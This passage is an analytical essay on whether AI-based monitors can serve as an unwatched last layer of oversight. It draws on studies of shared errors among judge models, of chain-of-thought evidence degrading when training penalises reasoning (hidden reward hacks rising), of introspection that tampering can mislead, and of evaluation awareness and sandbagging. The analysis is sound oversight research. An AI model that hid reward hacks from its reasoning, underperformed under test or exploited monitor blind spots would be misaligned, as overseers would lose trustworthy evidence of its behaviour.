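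G is therefore an ordinary last layer, and people have to examine it from outside. The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1982) notes that the interpreter doesn't show how 3-Lisp is finite. Des Rivières and Smith explain that programmers couldn't simply translate the interpreter into C or microcode, because control can pass from it into code supplied by the user. They had to develop a separate, closed program instead. Wand and Friedman later described the tower without using reflection in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*.

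### Architectures with a fixed top level

Soar is a general architecture for intelligent agents that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. It reasons about its own choices only when it gets stuck. Its rules propose actions and preferences among them, and a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to pick an action. If the preferences don't determine a choice, Soar opens a "substate", where it applies its rules to deciding what to choose. If it gets stuck there too, it can open another substate.

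Suppose a boiler controller written in Soar has one rule that proposes opening the gas valve and another that proposes closing it, with no preference between them. Soar creates a substate to resolve the tie, where the controller might simulate both actions and find that closing the valve leaves the house cold. It then returns a preference for opening the valve, and can store a new rule so that it doesn't get stuck on the same choice again.

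Every substate in Soar uses the same decision procedure, and no rule can rewrite it. Programmers can trust this procedure for reasons similar to those for trusting a separation kernel. The procedure is small and contains no knowledge about boilers, so they can examine it once and leave it alone when they change the rules. This argument doesn't extend to the rules. Soar creates a substate only when missing or contradictory knowledge leaves it unable to choose what to do, so if a single wrong rule opens the valve at 94 °C and no other rule contradicts it, Soar never creates one.

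The metacognitive loop, which Michael Anderson and Don Perlis proposed in the 2000s, adds a monitor to an existing program. The program supplies expectations, for instance that water warms while the gas is on. If the temperature falls instead, the loop notes the anomaly, assesses what might have caused it, and guides the program towards a response such as testing the thermometer. If the expectation still fails, the loop can try another response. It can therefore roughly check its own repairs, but only against the expectations it already has.

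MIDCA, an architecture by Michael Cox and colleagues, has two cycles of reasoning. The lower one perceives the world, plans and acts. The upper one, which no third cycle monitors, goes through similar steps, but it observes a record of the lower cycle's reasoning and acts by changing that cycle's goals or methods.

The case for stopping at one monitor in these two designs is practical. Another level would take computing time and need expectations about how a good monitor behaves, which are harder to write than expectations about water. ISO 26262 similarly leaves most three-fault combinations out of the count. Safety engineers can support that choice with failure rates, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an expectation is mistaken.

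### Size and specification

Language models can monitor themselves without a hand-written top level. A model writes an answer, and then the same model or a similar one is prompted to check whether the answer is right. This makes the monitor as complicated as the thing it monitors. To justify leaving it unmonitored, a designer would need some of the grounds engineers have for trusting their last layers: small size, a written specification, fixed behaviour, failures independent of the monitored part's, thorough tests and a safe way of failing.

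AI monitors fall furthest short on size. The smallest judge tested in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, whereas seL4 has about 10,000 lines of verified code. The software that runs a model can be short, but the model's answers depend on its parameters, and nobody can read those and work out which emails the model will approve. The model's size therefore rules out the complete analysis that James Anderson's panel demanded.

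A monitor's prompt might read, "Reply NO if the email contradicts the doctor's request." This doesn't define a contradiction precisely enough for anyone to prove that the model detects every one. Researchers use exam questions partly because an answer key avoids this difficulty. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also had models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own for 450 résumé-job pairs. They acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. If a model and a person disagree about a résumé, it isn't clear which is wrong.

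### Fixed behaviour and a training run at Google

An operator can keep a model's weights, which are most of its parameters, in read-only memory and check their fingerprint at every start. The operator can also have the model always choose the most probable next word, which makes its answers nearly repeatable. Any evidence about the monitor then at least applies to the version in use. As with seL4's proofs, the evidence has to be collected again after an update.

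Even when a monitor is frozen, the text it reads can change. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this evidence deteriorated during a small training run, not part of any production model. The training penalised reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, but the penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

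According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while characteristics of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

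Suppose the model began with 1,000 hacks in some fixed number of tasks, and that the total also rose by 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Unmentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that counted only mentioned hacks would have shown a 10% improvement while unmentioned hacks quadrupled. The 26% refers to signs of hacking in the solutions, so the real total may have risen by more or less. The result also comes from a single small run. Still, the monitor could have become less useful without changing at all.

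Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning). The article warns that people may then miss misbehaviour, or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers begin by training them on the misleading reasoning. In fairness to Anthropic, Redwood Research adds that the company's risk report didn't rely much on reading models' reasoning.

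For a model that monitors itself, the problem is worse, because every training step changes the monitor as well as the evidence.

### Shared errors

Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without discussing their work. Language models have more opportunities to do so, since many learn from overlapping text and some are modified copies of others. Kim and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

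| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, two models evaluated on HELM, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. A buyer who chose one to monitor the other would have had almost no protection on those questions.

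"By chance" here means choosing at random among the wrong answers. That baseline is low because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost any model or person. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. The source of the agreement makes little difference for monitoring, because the monitor misses the mistake either way.

The remaining protection also depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same questions. Suppose a working model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A monitor answers the same questions, also gets 100 wrong, and objects whenever the answers differ. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 10 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about three, which the monitor would miss. If instead half of the monitor's errors fell on questions that the working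 model got wrong, and 60% of those matched, the monitor would miss 30 mistakes. It would also object to only 50 correct answers instead of 90, so users might find it more pleasant to use.

Choosing a monitor from another company helps to a limited extent. On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 6.6 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy and other features. On HELM, the difference was 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. The most capable monitor available may therefore also be the most likely to share the errors of a capable working model.

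Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on many questions because both are right. With four options per question, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 81.3%. If the models agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Models with independent errors would score 0. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

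The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They then tested how an AI judge's similarity to a model affects its judgments of that model's answers. Nine models judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions graded with an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

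Across all the pairs, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation was legitimate, since more accurate models deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They could not establish that similarity causes the bias, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

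The models in these two papers are old, but the problem persists. The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 99.6%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody can tell which one without an answer key.

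### Looking inside the model

A model that could observe its own computation would have evidence that no reader of its output has. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting concepts in the networks of Anthropic's Claude models and asking the models about them:

1. He recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activity for the same request with other words. In a toy network with two numbers, if "dust" gives (5, 1) and the average is (2, 1), the pattern for dust is (3, 0).
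2. He told the model that a researcher could plant "thoughts" in its network, and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model answered, he added the pattern to its activity. At strength 2, the toy network would receive an extra (6, 0).
4. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a planted thought and identified the concept. The model also had to report the thought before writing the word, so that it could not simply infer the concept from its own text.

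Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the pattern at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. When he added no pattern, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials. The patterns did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model say yes. Some of the model's reports therefore seem to depend on its internal state, though another Claude model graded the answers.

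This ability would make a weak monitor. Its diagnostic coverage would be 20%, and in the car industry's standard even "low" coverage typically means 60%. Lindsey had also told the model what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave two answers out of 50 that suggested it had recognised the planted concept.

The failures would be hard to notice from outside. When the pattern for "ocean" was planted, the model said it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong patterns garbled the model's text, which a simple program could catch, but with a weaker pattern the model can report in normal-looking text that nothing is wrong.

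A related experiment shows that tampering can also mislead the monitor. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it didn't belong, and the model called it an accident when asked about it afterwards. When he had also planted the pattern for bread in the model's activity before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. An attacker or a fault that changes the internal state can therefore change the self-report to match. A reference monitor has to be protected from such changes.

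*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, uses a prompt that tells the model it will receive a planted thought on half of the trials. Faults would be much rarer in real use. Finding no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If one answer in 10,000 involved a fault, a monitor with a 3% false-alarm rate and a 20% detection rate would raise 1,500 false alarms for every fault it found.

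Newer models may do better. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models that Lindsey tested and also the best at this task, although capability didn't strongly predict success among the others. Training also made a large difference, and some versions trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had planted. Engineers would therefore need to retest a model's introspection after every change to its training.

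### Testing and safe failure

AI monitors are easy to test in bulk. A company can give a frozen model 1,000 labelled emails overnight, and if it misjudges 50 of them, its error rate on emails of that kind is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The test can also use real mistakes by the working model and count how many the monitor misses, so the company doesn't have to assume that the two models err independently. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known answers in this way.

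Such tests work well for errors that happen often. Littlewood and Strigini's limit applies when the errors must be extremely rare, and the tests don't predict what happens when an attacker chooses the input. They also cover only what somebody thought to test. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

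Unlike a watchdog timer, a language model may respond differently because it is being tested. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an assessment of "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". A tester who can't rule these out doesn't know whether a good score will carry over to real use.

A monitor can be made to fail safely in some cases. A small deterministic program can hold every email until the monitor returns the single word "approve" within ten seconds. If the monitor crashes, runs out of memory or produces nonsense, the email stays where it is, just as an engine's output stages turn off when its watchdog module stops working. But the monitor can also wrongly approve the email about Ms Okafor's tablets, on time and in the right format, and nothing distinguishes that answer from a correct approval.

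### Whether an AI monitor can go unwatched

The best argument for AI monitors is that they can judge meaning, which no timer or access rule can do. The working model mixed up two patients' notes and wrote "stop" in the email where the doctor's request said "keep". A second language model that has both the request and the email can compare them, and it may well catch the mistake even if it is the same type of model, because a fresh check against the right notes needn't repeat the mix-up.

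The monitor doesn't have to be very good to be worth having, as long as somebody can deal with its false alarms. If it can only block emails, and it misses 60 of 200 real mistakes in a test, it still prevents 70% of the harm from mistakes of that kind. The 60 already include the mistakes it misses because it has the same flaws as the system it checks.

These are good reasons to add an AI monitor, but they don't justify leaving it unwatched. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for a channel that may be perfect can't justify that either, because a single observed failure rules out perfection, and language models fail in ordinary tests. Having the monitor review its own judgments adds little because the review comes from the same weights, and a model that has misread a sentence may misread it again. This limitation doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

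The remaining option is to end the chain of monitors where the risk is acceptable. A company could reasonably leave an AI monitor as the only check on whether its agent's emails give the right meeting times. The company can measure the error rate, the emails resemble those used to test the monitor, and a missed mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time. For emails about heart tablets, a 30% miss rate is far too high for the last layer, and a lower rate measured on last month's emails may not hold for a new drug, an attacker's document or an updated model. The medical practice would still need a pharmacist or a prescription database that can catch what the monitor misses.
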